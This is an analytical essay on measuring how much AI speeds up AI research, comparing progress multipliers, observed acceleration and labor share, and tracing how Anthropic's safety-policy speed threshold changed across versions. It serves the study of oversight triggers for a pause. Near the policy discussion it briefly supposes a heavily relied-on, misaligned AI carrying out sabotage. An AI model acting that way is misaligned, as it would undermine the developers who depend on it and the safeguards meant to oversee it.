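# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, as an alternative to labor-share triggers for a pause

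## What a progress multiplier measures

AI companies use their own AI systems to build the next ones. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this practice AI R&D automation. AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026 describes a feedback loop this could create, in which more capable AI speeds up the research that produces still more capable AI. If this self-acceleration goes far enough, new capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can measure them or build safeguards against them.

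Some people therefore want AI development to pause, or stricter safeguards to take effect, before the loop runs away. Such a plan needs an observable sign of when to act. The obvious one is the share of the research that AI does, since a company that hands most of its research to AI is plainly some way toward a runaway loop. The other candidate is the speed of progress. In November 2026, amid calls for a slowdown, the news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The figure came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the commentary that followed, the blogger Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) raised the possibility of stopping the laboratories and cited both METR's speed estimate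 and an extrapolation in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

A progress multiplier is a measure of speed, expressing how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI assistance than they would without it. The literature usually calls it the "AI R&D progress multiplier", a term that AI 2027, a scenario of AI development published in April 2025, did much to popularize. *Takeoff Forecast*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), who both co-wrote the scenario, first estimated how long human researchers alone, with a fixed supply of hardware, would take to get from one level of AI to the next, then divided that time by the multiplier. For example, they estimated that it would take about four years of purely human work to get from an AI that outdoes the best human coders to one that outdoes the best human AI researchers, with a 15% chance that it would take none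 because the coder would already be a full researcher. They guessed that AI help would multiply progress by 5 at the start of that stretch and by 25 at the end, which shortens the four years to under four months. For still more capable systems they guessed 250 and 2,000. They were open about how much of this rested on intuition.

### The definition, and the half of it nobody sees

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by imagining the leading AI project under two conditions. In one, the project uses AI to speed up algorithmic progress, which means getting better at turning computing power into capability. In the other, it may not. Neither version may add more than a sliver of extra computing power, about 1%. The multiplier is then a ratio of two speeds:

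$$\text{progress multiplier} = \frac{\text{speed of algorithmic progress with AI assistance}}{\text{speed of algorithmic progress without it, all else equal}}$$

If the project would need five weeks without AI to get as far as it gets in one week with AI, the multiplier is 5. A multiplier of 1 means AI makes no difference.

Only the top of this fraction can be measured, and even that is difficult. Nobody can observe the bottom, because a company that has useful AI uses it, and there is no company with the same staff and computers that goes without. Any multiplier therefore depends on an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI. One possible estimate is the company's own pace a year or two earlier. The "twice as quickly" in the AP report is this sort of comparison between present and past speed, which measures observed acceleration. Observed acceleration equals AI's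 contribution only if nothing else changed in the meantime, but companies also hire, buy more computers and switch to new training methods, and the easier problems run out.

The words "without AI" also need a precise definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude only systems from after 2024. Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), which uses a closely related measure, compares against the systems that the public could use in January 2023. Multipliers with different baselines are not quite comparable, though the difference is probably small because early models helped researchers so little. Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that the imaginary company kept hiring at the historical rate. Otherwise, a company that let people go because AI had replaced them would see its multiplier rise, because its smaller staff would make slower progress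 without AI.

AI assistance is harder to define in training, where developers routinely use existing models to generate training data and grade a new model's answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't count these uses as assistance. In their definition, the company without AI may still use models in such a "static role", and as subjects of experiments, but not to improve the training process or to think up and run experiments. A reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out that training today's reasoning models might not work at all without the help of other models. If that help counted, even a fairly old model might already have more than doubled the value of research labor, which nobody intends the measure to show. Greenblatt replied that only work employees would otherwise do, or typically do, should count, and conceded that this makes the definition less precise. The reader then raised the opposite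 problem, that an AI that was mediocre at the tasks people do but superb at mass-producing training environments could set off runaway progress while the measure stayed under 2. The reader thought this unlikely in the short term, but if it happened, an alarm based on the measure could miss it.

### Algorithms, compute and effective compute

AI models improve for two broad reasons. Developers use more training compute, the computing power used to train a model, and they find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. Effective compute combines both in one measure. METR (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between an older and a newer model as the factor by which a team would have had to increase its compute to match the newer model using the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt those algorithms.

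Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it trains another with 400 units, using improved algorithms that need only a quarter as much compute for the same result. With the old algorithms, the new model would have taken 1,600 units. Effective compute has grown 16-fold, a factor of 4 from more compute times a factor of 4 from better algorithms.

Counting doublings is the natural way to compare speeds because the factors multiply. Growth of 16-fold is four doublings, two from each source. "Twice as fast" means eight doublings in the year, which is 256-fold growth, not 32-fold.

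Progress multipliers are easy to confuse with "compute multipliers", a term Anthropic has used for its algorithmic innovations. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes effective compute as training compute times compute multipliers. A compute multiplier is a gain in efficiency, like the factor of 4 above, while a progress multiplier compares the speeds at which such gains arrive. If people had found all of that factor of 4 unaided, the progress multiplier for the year would be 1.

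Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that new algorithms may eventually reach abilities that older methods could not have reached with any amount of compute. The scale can't measure that progress, because no finite increase in compute would have let the older methods match it.

### Four speeds in one laboratory

Much confusion about AI's effect on research comes from treating four different numbers as one, because each can truthfully be the N in "AI makes us N times faster". The last column gives their values at an imaginary laboratory.

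| Quantity | What gets faster | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on one task | A single kind of work, such as coding | 10 |
| Researcher uplift | A researcher's effective output, as if the researcher worked faster at everything | 2 |
| Progress multiplier | The improvement of algorithms | 1.5 |
| Overall rate of progress, against the same laboratory without AI | The capabilities of the best models, from all causes together | 1.25 |

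Researchers at this laboratory spend half of a 40-hour week on code and the rest on reading, choosing experiments and arguing over results. AI agents make the coding ten times faster and help with nothing else. A week's work now takes 22 hours, 2 for the code and 20 for everything else, so the researchers get through their old mix of work 1.8 times as fast. They will also shift the mix a little toward things that code can do, because coding is now faster, so we assume an uplift of 2.

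Survey data show a smaller version of the example's drop from 10 to 2. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These self-reported figures may be inaccurate, but it makes sense that value would rise less than speed, because some of the extra output consists of things nobody would have bothered to make by hand.

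Researcher uplift is the least intuitive of the four numbers. Cotra describes an uplift of 10 as putting every researcher in a time warp bubble, where they live through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done per hour as one person. Under Greenblatt's similar definition, AI accelerates research labor by a factor of Y if it is as useful to the company as having its employees run Y times faster.

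Suppose AI lets a laboratory's researchers work at double speed and come up with ideas twice as fast. They still test those ideas on the same computers, so each idea gets half as much compute for experiments. Some experiments can be made smaller without losing much, while others have to wait. Algorithms therefore improve perhaps 1.5 times as fast as they would have without AI, and this ratio is the progress multiplier.

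How steep this drop can get is clear from Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for their superhuman coder. They suppose that it speeds up coding about 100-fold, and then ask what a company could do with nearly free code while its computers stay the same:

- It could turn all its computers over to one urgent project at a time, since the project no longer stops to write code (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times).
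- It could favor research that needs only small experiments (1.2 to 2).
- It could catch bugs before a run starts and cut failing runs short (1.2 to 2).
- It could run more elaborate experiments, testing several variables at once (1.1 to 1.5).
- Against this, the AI coders are copies of one another and share their blind spots (0.8 to 1).

These guesses multiply to about 5.8, and further adjustments bring the forecast to 5. So a 100-fold speedup in coding yields a fivefold multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland say themselves that every input is a guess, so the exact result deserves little weight. The reasoning for why the multiplier is much smaller than the coding speedup is stronger, because faster coding does not shorten a training run.

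The last step is to include training compute, which in the imaginary laboratory grows fourfold a year whether or not AI helps with research, because that growth depends on money and chips. Without AI, the laboratory's algorithms would also improve fourfold a year, so effective compute would grow 16-fold. With a multiplier of 1.5, the algorithms make a year and a half of progress in a year, which is an eightfold gain, and effective compute grows 32-fold. That is five doublings a year instead of four, so progress is 1.25 times as fast. AI could therefore make an engineer's work there ten times faster while speeding up the laboratory's overall progress by a quarter.

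The size of this last drop depends on the share of progress that comes from algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume about half, as in the example. Greenblatt assumed two fifths, and estimated that accelerating labor threefold would speed up overall progress by about 1.6 times.

The same steps can be run in reverse, from overall progress back to research labor, and the numbers then get larger. Cotra starts with a doubling of Anthropic's overall progress and supposes that AI caused it, which would require algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, and infers that AI would initially have had to speed up research labor about 4 to 9 times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the figure might now be nearer 10, though Cotra calls it very uncertain.

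Even specialists can confuse the levels. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from Anthropic's code output that coding agents had raised researcher uplift there to about 2.8, which would make research and development about 1.8 times as fast. On the same assumptions, doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa compared this with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which concerns a doubling of the company's overall progress. But Kwa's calculation covers only the step from labor to research. Cotra's also includes the growth of training compute, which is most of the reason Cotra's requirement is higher for what sounds like the same doubling.

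Which of the four numbers to use depends on the purpose. Greenblatt prefers labor acceleration for discussing how dangerous a given AI might be, because it depends more on the AI itself and less on how many chips its owner has. The overall rate is more useful for judging how soon the next dangerous capability will arrive.

### Labor share

A labor share, by contrast, measures the fraction of AI research work that AI does or leads. There is no standard way to calculate it, and counting tasks, hours or lines of code can give widely different answers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat the extent of automation and the rate of AI progress as separate quantities to track. To track the extent, they suggest looking at how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes to capital rather than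 staff. They do not expect any single metric to be enough.

AI's share of the labor can rise without research speeding up much. A company could hand nine tenths of its tasks to AI and gain little if the remaining tenth, or the supply of computing power, still limits progress. Research can also speed up a lot while people still do much of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a case in which people carry out every experiment by hand, which takes half of their time, yet progress more than doubles because AI picks much better experiments to run.

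## How company policies define a speed threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, lists AI capabilities that call for stronger protections. One of them is the automation of AI research. In March 2025 the policy had two tests for this, one about the work AI could take over and one about how fast AI improves. Anthropic has since rewritten the speed test three times. The rewrites changed what anyone would have to measure, and the latest version depends on the difference between a progress multiplier and observed acceleration.

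### From a thousandfold year to a doubled rate

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) defined two levels of research automation. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling here means the growth of effective compute.

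Anthropic put a rough number on that acceleration. It estimated that from early 2018 to early 2024 effective compute grew about 35-fold a year, the product of three factors:

- 4.2 from more training compute
- 2.8 from more efficient algorithms
- 3 from post-training enhancements, the further tuning and tools that developers add after a model's main training run

The threshold was two years of 35-fold annual growth achieved in one year. That is 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

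The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. With a factor of 2, the threshold would have been about 550-fold growth, and with a factor of 4, about 2,200-fold. Still, an outsider could picture applying this test. It compared present growth with growth over a fixed historical period, and it was based on the world's most capable model, so a company that sped up only by catching up with its rivals would not have triggered it. The heading referred to acceleration caused by AI, but the numerical test did not depend on the cause, so thousandfold growth in a year would have counted even if it came entirely from chips. This mattered little in practice, because training compute would then have had to grow more than a hundredfold in a year.

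The labor level became hard to apply sooner. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of AI R&D-4. But Anthropic (2026) admitted in its running log of policy changes that ruling the level out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy and dropped both numbered levels. The working test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was whether a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new policy omitted the figures of 35 and 1,000, as well as the reference to effective compute, without which "progress" was undefined.

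Readers noticed that "doubling progress" could mean doubling the growth of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. In the imaginary laboratory described earlier, AI raised researcher uplift to 2, so the laboratory would have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading. But its overall progress rose only from four doublings of effective compute a year to five, and it would need eight on the capabilities reading.

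In April 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled the matter in favor of aggregate capabilities. Anthropic described this as a clarification, which seems fair, since the 2025 test already measured effective compute. The policy also made a bigger change by replacing the baseline. Anthropic would now compare the present rate of progress with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", rather than with the rate from 2018 to 2024. The historical average is more or less a matter of record, but the new baseline can't be observed. It is the denominator of a progress multiplier, applied here to progress from all causes.

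Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), restores a historical baseline and keeps the counterfactual one. The intervening versions dealt with other matters. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still in force on November 12, when the newsletter writer Zinner examined the threshold in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

| Version | What must double | Compared with | Role of AI |
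|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model | The average for early 2018 to early 2024 | In the heading, but not in the numerical test |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "AI progress", undefined | 2018 to 2024 | A model must be able to produce the speedup |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | Plausibly a substantial cause |
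| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities | That expected rate, and also the fastest extended rate seen without significant AI contributions | Plausibly a substantial cause |

### The test in force, clause by clause

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets out two ways to cross the threshold. One, introduced in version 3.1, is an extreme form of labor test. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of 5. This test doesn't measure speed, so an AI that only matched the people it replaced would pass without making research any faster.

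The other way is the speed test, whose core criterion is to "double the rate of progress" in aggregate capabilities. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. The numbers are only illustrative, but the growth needed to meet the threshold depends heavily on the baseline. Measured against 2025, when a normal year meant 35-fold growth, an 81-fold year would amount to about 1.2 years of progress, well short of the two years required.

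Because the test covers progress from all causes, it takes a progress multiplier well above 2 to pass it through AI assistance alone. Let *a* be the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms, counted in doublings, and let *m* be the progress multiplier. If training compute keeps growing at its normal pace, overall progress runs at (1 − *a*) + *am* times its normal speed. Setting this equal to 2 gives

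$$m = 1 + \frac{1}{a}$$

In the 9-fold example, algorithms supply half of the progress, so the multiplier has to be 3. Compute still grows threefold while algorithms improve 27-fold (three years' worth), which gives 3 × 27 = 81. The 2025 estimates attribute about 60% of progress to algorithms and post-training together, so the required multiplier is about 2.7. A threshold set at a progress multiplier of 2 would be reached earlier than Anthropic's, even though both can be described as "twice as fast".

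The comparison then has two parts. Write *g* for the present rate of progress, *c* for the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and *h* for the fastest extended rate it has observed without them. Version 3.1 required only the first of these conditions, while version 3.4 requires both:

$$g \ge 2c \qquad \text{and} \qquad g \ge 2h$$

The ratio *g*/*c* is the equivalent of the progress multiplier for progress as a whole. The ratio *g*/*h* is a form of observed acceleration, measured against the best earlier period.

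A footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations. This requirement makes sense because one lucky model could otherwise set a record that no later trend would double. But Anthropic does not define a generation, and the time three generations take depends on how often a company releases models. The policy also does not define how much help from AI is "significant", which determines when the AI-free record ends.

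That second gap can move the threshold a long way, so a judgment about what caused an old speedup can determine whether a new one counts. As Zinner recounts, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August 2026 risk report that a speedup in 2025 had come from factors other than AI. If a speedup like that lasts three generations, it counts toward the record, and the threshold becomes double the faster pace. For example, if people and chips raised progress to 1.5 times its old speed for that long, the threshold would rise from 2 to 3 times the old speed, whereas it would stay at 2 if AI had caused the speedup.

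Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough to meet the threshold. Forecasts have counted since 2025, when the wording was "observed or projected". Zinner explains that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind the models tested is already finished, so a company that waited for the trend would be making its safety decision after that research was done. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on what it expects from future models. Outsiders find such forecasts hard to check, and Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify in the announcement which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

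It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. This standard is lenient because "plausible" is much weaker than "probable" and Anthropic gives no minimum share for "substantially". The final condition is stricter, requiring that continuing the trend seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration". Anthropic's April wording required only that the trend "could lead" there, which is true of almost any trend in which AI helps to build AI.

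### Two cases that pull the measures apart

Two simple cases show how far a progress multiplier and observed acceleration can diverge when something besides AI assistance changes.

In the first case, research is getting harder. A laboratory's training compute never grows, so all of its progress comes from algorithms. At the start, its researchers double effective compute four times a year without AI. Two years later, the easy ideas have run out, and the same researchers would manage only two doublings a year without AI, but with it they still achieve four. The progress multiplier is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, because the laboratory moves twice as fast as it would without AI. Its pace hasn't changed since the start, so observed acceleration is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and someone who followed only model releases would see no speedup.

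In the second case AI contributes nothing. Take the laboratory from Anthropic's example, with its normal 9-fold year, and suppose that a huge purchase of chips lets it increase training compute 27-fold in a year where it used to manage threefold. Its algorithms improve threefold, as always. Effective compute grows 27 × 3 = 81-fold, so observed acceleration is 2. The progress multiplier is 1. (In reality more chips would also allow more experiments, which would speed up the algorithms somewhat. The example ignores this.)

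Each of the two baselines in version 3.4 screens out one of these cases. The table adds two more laboratories that start from the 9-fold year and reach 81-fold growth. One gets there through AI assistance alone, and the other half through AI and half through chips, with its compute and algorithms each growing 9-fold.

| Case | Progress multiplier | Observed acceleration | Double the expected rate? | Double the fastest earlier rate? |
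|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps a slowing field at constant speed | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| A compute surge, with no help from AI | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |
| AI assistance and extra compute, half each | 2 | 2 | No | Yes |
| AI assistance alone | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The half-and-half laboratory does not meet the threshold, even though its progress is twice as fast as ever before and AI has doubled the speed of its algorithmic research. Without AI, it would still have had the extra chips, and its effective compute would have grown 9 × 3 = 27-fold. That is three threefold steps, compared with the four it actually took, so AI made overall progress only a third faster.

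This verdict assumes that the "expected" rate is that of a laboratory with the same chips and no AI. The wording also allows the expected rate to be the old trend carried forward. On that reading, the half-and-half laboratory passes both comparisons and would probably satisfy the clause on causes, since AI supplied half of the speedup. The compute surge would also pass both comparisons, and only the clause on causes would exclude it. The mixed case is likely to be the real one, because a company that is doing well from AI tends to buy more chips while its AI gets more useful, but the policy's text leaves unclear whether that case meets the threshold.

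### Why Anthropic rejected the purely counterfactual test

The first case is the main reason Anthropic revised the speed test in version 3.4. According to the changelog, people discussing the policy had asked whether the threshold would apply if overall progress were constant or slowing, but dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI. The April wording left this unclear, because such a laboratory does make progress at twice the rate expected without AI. In July, Anthropic said the threshold would not apply, because it is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" (another name for self-acceleration), not a steady pace. Anthropic reasoned that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, and the slowdown continues, there could be a strong argument for expecting progress to continue at the same speed.

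This is a good argument against using the multiplier on its own. After another two years, the slowing laboratory's researchers would manage only one doubling a year by themselves, but AI would multiply their speed by 4, so the laboratory would still achieve four doublings. The multiplier would have doubled again, yet new capabilities would arrive at the same pace as at the beginning, and people who build safeguards would have as much time as before between one level of capability and the next. The rising multiplier would measure how much the laboratory depends on AI, which is worth knowing but is different from a runaway.

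The best reply is that the argument works only while the two forces happen to cancel. Suppose the slowdown stops after the second year, perhaps because someone opens up a new line of research. Two years later, the researchers alone would still manage two doublings a year. AI multiplies their speed by 4, as before, so the laboratory makes eight doublings a year, twice its old pace. Until the slowdown stopped, this laboratory had the same observed acceleration of 1 and the same multiplier of 2 as the one that never sped up.

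Neither measure would have shown in advance which of the two futures was coming. A trigger set at a multiplier of 2 would have fired in both laboratories, as a timely warning in one and a false alarm in the other. A trigger set at an observed acceleration of 2 would not have fired in either laboratory until its pace had doubled. Which trigger is preferable depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a late one, and on how common each future is. Even a constant pace may not be stable, because the AI gets better every year and the pace stays constant only if research keeps getting harder at a matching rate.

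Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", partly addresses this problem, because a company that foresees the end of the slowdown can act before the speed doubles. But the end of the slowdown is hard to foresee, and Anthropic's own record is mixed. Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus for the company's share offering. In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened.

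Relying on AI for half of one's progress is also dangerous at any speed, since a misaligned system in that position could do a great deal of damage. But Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that a developer relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, so the speed threshold doesn't have to cover this danger. On balance, Anthropic's reason seems right for a threshold that marks the start of a runaway, but weak as grounds for ignoring a high multiplier. The two measures could be used together. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences, and a multiplier threshold would come earlier, though it would not be easier to measure.

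The opposite worry is that the present test excludes the compute surge, which the historical test of 2025 would have registered if it were large enough. The exclusion is deliberate and fits the aim of catching self-acceleration, because buying chips does not lead to a larger purchase the way better AI may lead to still better AI. To sustain an 81-fold year through chips alone, the laboratory would have to increase its training compute 27-fold again every year. While the surge lasts, however, it affects safety work in the same way as any other doubling. One reason Anthropic gives for the threshold is that faster AI progress could make all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly, and a surge in compute would do that too.

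The July revision made Anthropic's speed test harder to meet, which matters to anyone who wants to hold the company to it. Version 3.4 kept every condition of the April test in version 3.1, added a second baseline, and replaced "could lead" with "seems likely to lead". Anything that meets the July test therefore also meets the April one, but meeting the April test doesn't guarantee meeting the July one. Anthropic may already have been close to the threshold when it made the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the new version took effect.

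Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects to the habit of revising these policies, though its only complaint about the new wording on AI research is that it is harder to parse. Such policies were originally meant to commit a company in advance to doing one thing if another happened. Mowshowitz now expects that a laboratory whose model technically crosses a threshold, in a way that seems harmless, will change the threshold or find some way around it. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules on good evidence, because rules that can never be loosened will never be strict in the first place, but wants a much higher bar when the event in question is already in sight. Anthropic's defense would be that it was correcting a definition that had, in the changelog's words, "proven difficult to operationalize". The constant-speed case is a real flaw in the April test,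 but an outsider can tell a correction from a convenient change only by judging the argument for it.

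## What economic models say about labor, compute and progress

Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, but most of the evidence on AI's effect concerns researchers, such as how much faster they work or how much more code they write. To connect the two, forecasters use a production function, an economic formula for how much output a given mix of inputs will produce. They use it to convert a gain in researchers' productivity into a progress multiplier, from which they calculate the overall rate of progress. The calculation is easy, but the result depends heavily on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

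### From uplift to overall progress

Research on algorithms has two main inputs, labor and experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas. The simplest way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. With *L* for labor, *E* for experiment compute and *R* for research effort,

$$R = L^{\alpha} E^{1-\alpha}$$

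The exponents on labor and compute add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort, while doubling only one raises it by less. Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, puts the labor exponent *α* at about 0.55, which leaves about 0.45 for compute. With those values, doubling labor multiplies research effort by about 1.46, and doubling experiment compute multiplies it by about 1.37.

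A progress multiplier compares a laboratory that has AI with the same laboratory without it. Both have the same computers, so *E* cancels out of the comparison. If AI gives researchers an uplift of *U*, the multiplier *m* is

$$m = U^{\alpha}$$

The last step brings training compute back in. As before, *a* is the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms, counted in doublings. Then

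$$\text{overall rate, relative to normal} = (1-a) + a\,U^{\alpha}$$

In Anthropic's illustrative year, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold. Doubling the overall rate through AI alone requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, or 3 cubed, so the multiplier on the pace of algorithmic progress has to be 3. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, that multiplier requires an uplift of 3 to the power 1/0.55, or about 7. If labor and compute matter equally, so that both exponents are 0.5, it requires an uplift of 3 squared, or 9.

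Doubling only algorithmic progress takes a much smaller uplift. The multiplier then has to be 2, which requires an uplift of about 3.5 with Greenblatt's exponent and 4 with equal exponents. Published arguments confuse these two targets. Kwa compared an uplift of 3.5 with Anthropic's threshold, but that figure is for doubling algorithmic progress alone, and the threshold requires about twice as much uplift.

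The table gives the required uplift for a range of exponents. Greenblatt considers labor exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The last column uses Greenblatt's view that algorithms supply two thirds of progress rather than half.

| Labor exponent | Uplift that doubles algorithmic progress | Uplift that doubles overall progress, if algorithms supply half of it | The same, if algorithms supply two thirds |
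|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 | 21 |

The bottom row helps explain a public disagreement. In its documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a productivity uplift of about 4 from a staff survey and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40. Greenblatt was very skeptical, because an uplift of 40 should far more than double progress. Greenblatt estimated that doubling would take an uplift of about 5, and the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, gives about 8. But the same formula gives a figure near 40 with a labor exponent of 0.3 and an even split between algorithms and compute, so the gap between 5 and 40 could come from different values for those two parameters alone. Anthropic had not published its model, so it may have reached its estimate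 another way. The survey's figure of 4 may also have measured something looser than uplift in the strict sense.

These choices matter much less at Greenblatt's own guess for the uplift at Anthropic in April 2026, which was about 1.55. That uplift gives a multiplier of 1.27 and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast as normal.

One way to estimate the labor exponent is to look at budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between staff and compute until each input's share of the budget equals its exponent. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would put the labor exponent near 0.33 and the required uplift at 27. The budget share is probably better read as a rough lower bound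 on the exponent, because a larger payroll buys more people, whereas uplift makes the same people faster, and Greenblatt considers speed much more valuable than headcount.

The share of progress that comes from algorithms is just as uncertain. For pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic improvement ranging from 1.5-fold a year in small models to threefold. Estimates that include later stages reach tenfold. If compute triples while algorithms improve tenfold, algorithms supply two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes.

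### Easy ideas run out

The formulas so far give the speed at the moment an uplift arrives. Keeping up that speed is harder, because a laboratory can find each idea only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Later improvements take more work. Economists call this diminishing returns to research, and a standard way to write it is

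$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} \propto \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here *A* is the efficiency that algorithms have already reached, and *β* describes how quickly further gains get harder. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Progress stays steady only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty.

The return to research, *λ*/*β*, is the number of doublings of efficiency the laboratory gets for each doubling of effort. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms, staff and experiment compute have each grown about threefold a year, which makes the return 1. On that assumption, AI companies have had to triple their research effort every year to keep algorithms improving threefold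 a year.

If the laboratory in the example gets a lasting uplift of 7.4 overnight, and *λ* and *β* are both 1, its algorithms at first improve three times as fast as before. But it also uses up ideas three times as fast, while its staff and computers grow at their old pace. Over the first year its algorithms improve 7-fold, compared with the normal 3-fold and the 27-fold they would reach if the faster pace lasted all year. By the end of that year they are improving only 1.3 times as fast as before the uplift. Eventually the old pace returns, and the laboratory is left one year ahead of where it would have been.

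The progress multiplier stays at 3 throughout, because the laboratory would lose two thirds of its algorithmic speed without its AI. Observed acceleration falls from 2 to about 1.1 over a year. The result is the same situation that led Anthropic to revise its threshold, in which AI matters a great deal but the pace of progress barely changes. Here research became harder because AI used up the easy ideas sooner, not because of anything outside the laboratory.

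The uplift would have to keep rising to maintain the doubled overall pace. Research effort would need to grow 27-fold in the year. Extra staff and computers supply a factor of 3, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of 9. With a labor exponent of 0.55, that requires a 54-fold increase in uplift, from about 7 to about 400. Whether the feedback sustains itself depends on whether better AI can raise uplift that quickly.

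Cotra uses the same reasoning to estimate that doubling Anthropic's overall progress required an uplift of 4 to 9 at first and perhaps 10 by November 2026. Cotra treats labor and experiment compute as equally important, so the uplift is the square of the multiplier, which Cotra puts at 2 to 3. The increase to 10 comes from diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, hiring and new computers together offset the growing difficulty of research. They could not fully offset it at the new pace, so AI had to make up the difference for several months.

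Under the example's assumptions, keeping algorithms improving at twice their old speed would require an uplift of 4 to grow to 10, Cotra's figure, in about five months. Keeping them at three times the old speed would require an uplift of 9 to grow past 50 in the same period. This suggests that 10 is on the low side, fitting the bottom of the range better than the top, unless the speedup came on gradually or the return to research is well above 1.

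The return may well be above 1. Tadepalli's table of published central estimates has 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The difference matters because at a return of 2, keeping algorithms improving 27-fold a year would take about fivefold annual growth in research effort, instead of the 27-fold growth needed at a return of 1. Much of the spread comes from the difficulty of measuring algorithmic progress, for which the estimates Tadepalli uses differ by a factor of ten.

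Kwa warns that a threshold based only on AI's contribution would leave out other growth in research effort. If experiment compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be about 5 times what it is today, but AI would account for only a doubling of it. The warning is correct about effort, but the speed of progress would rise by less than effort because of diminishing returns, as part of the extra effort would go toward finding harder ideas.

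### How well labor can replace compute

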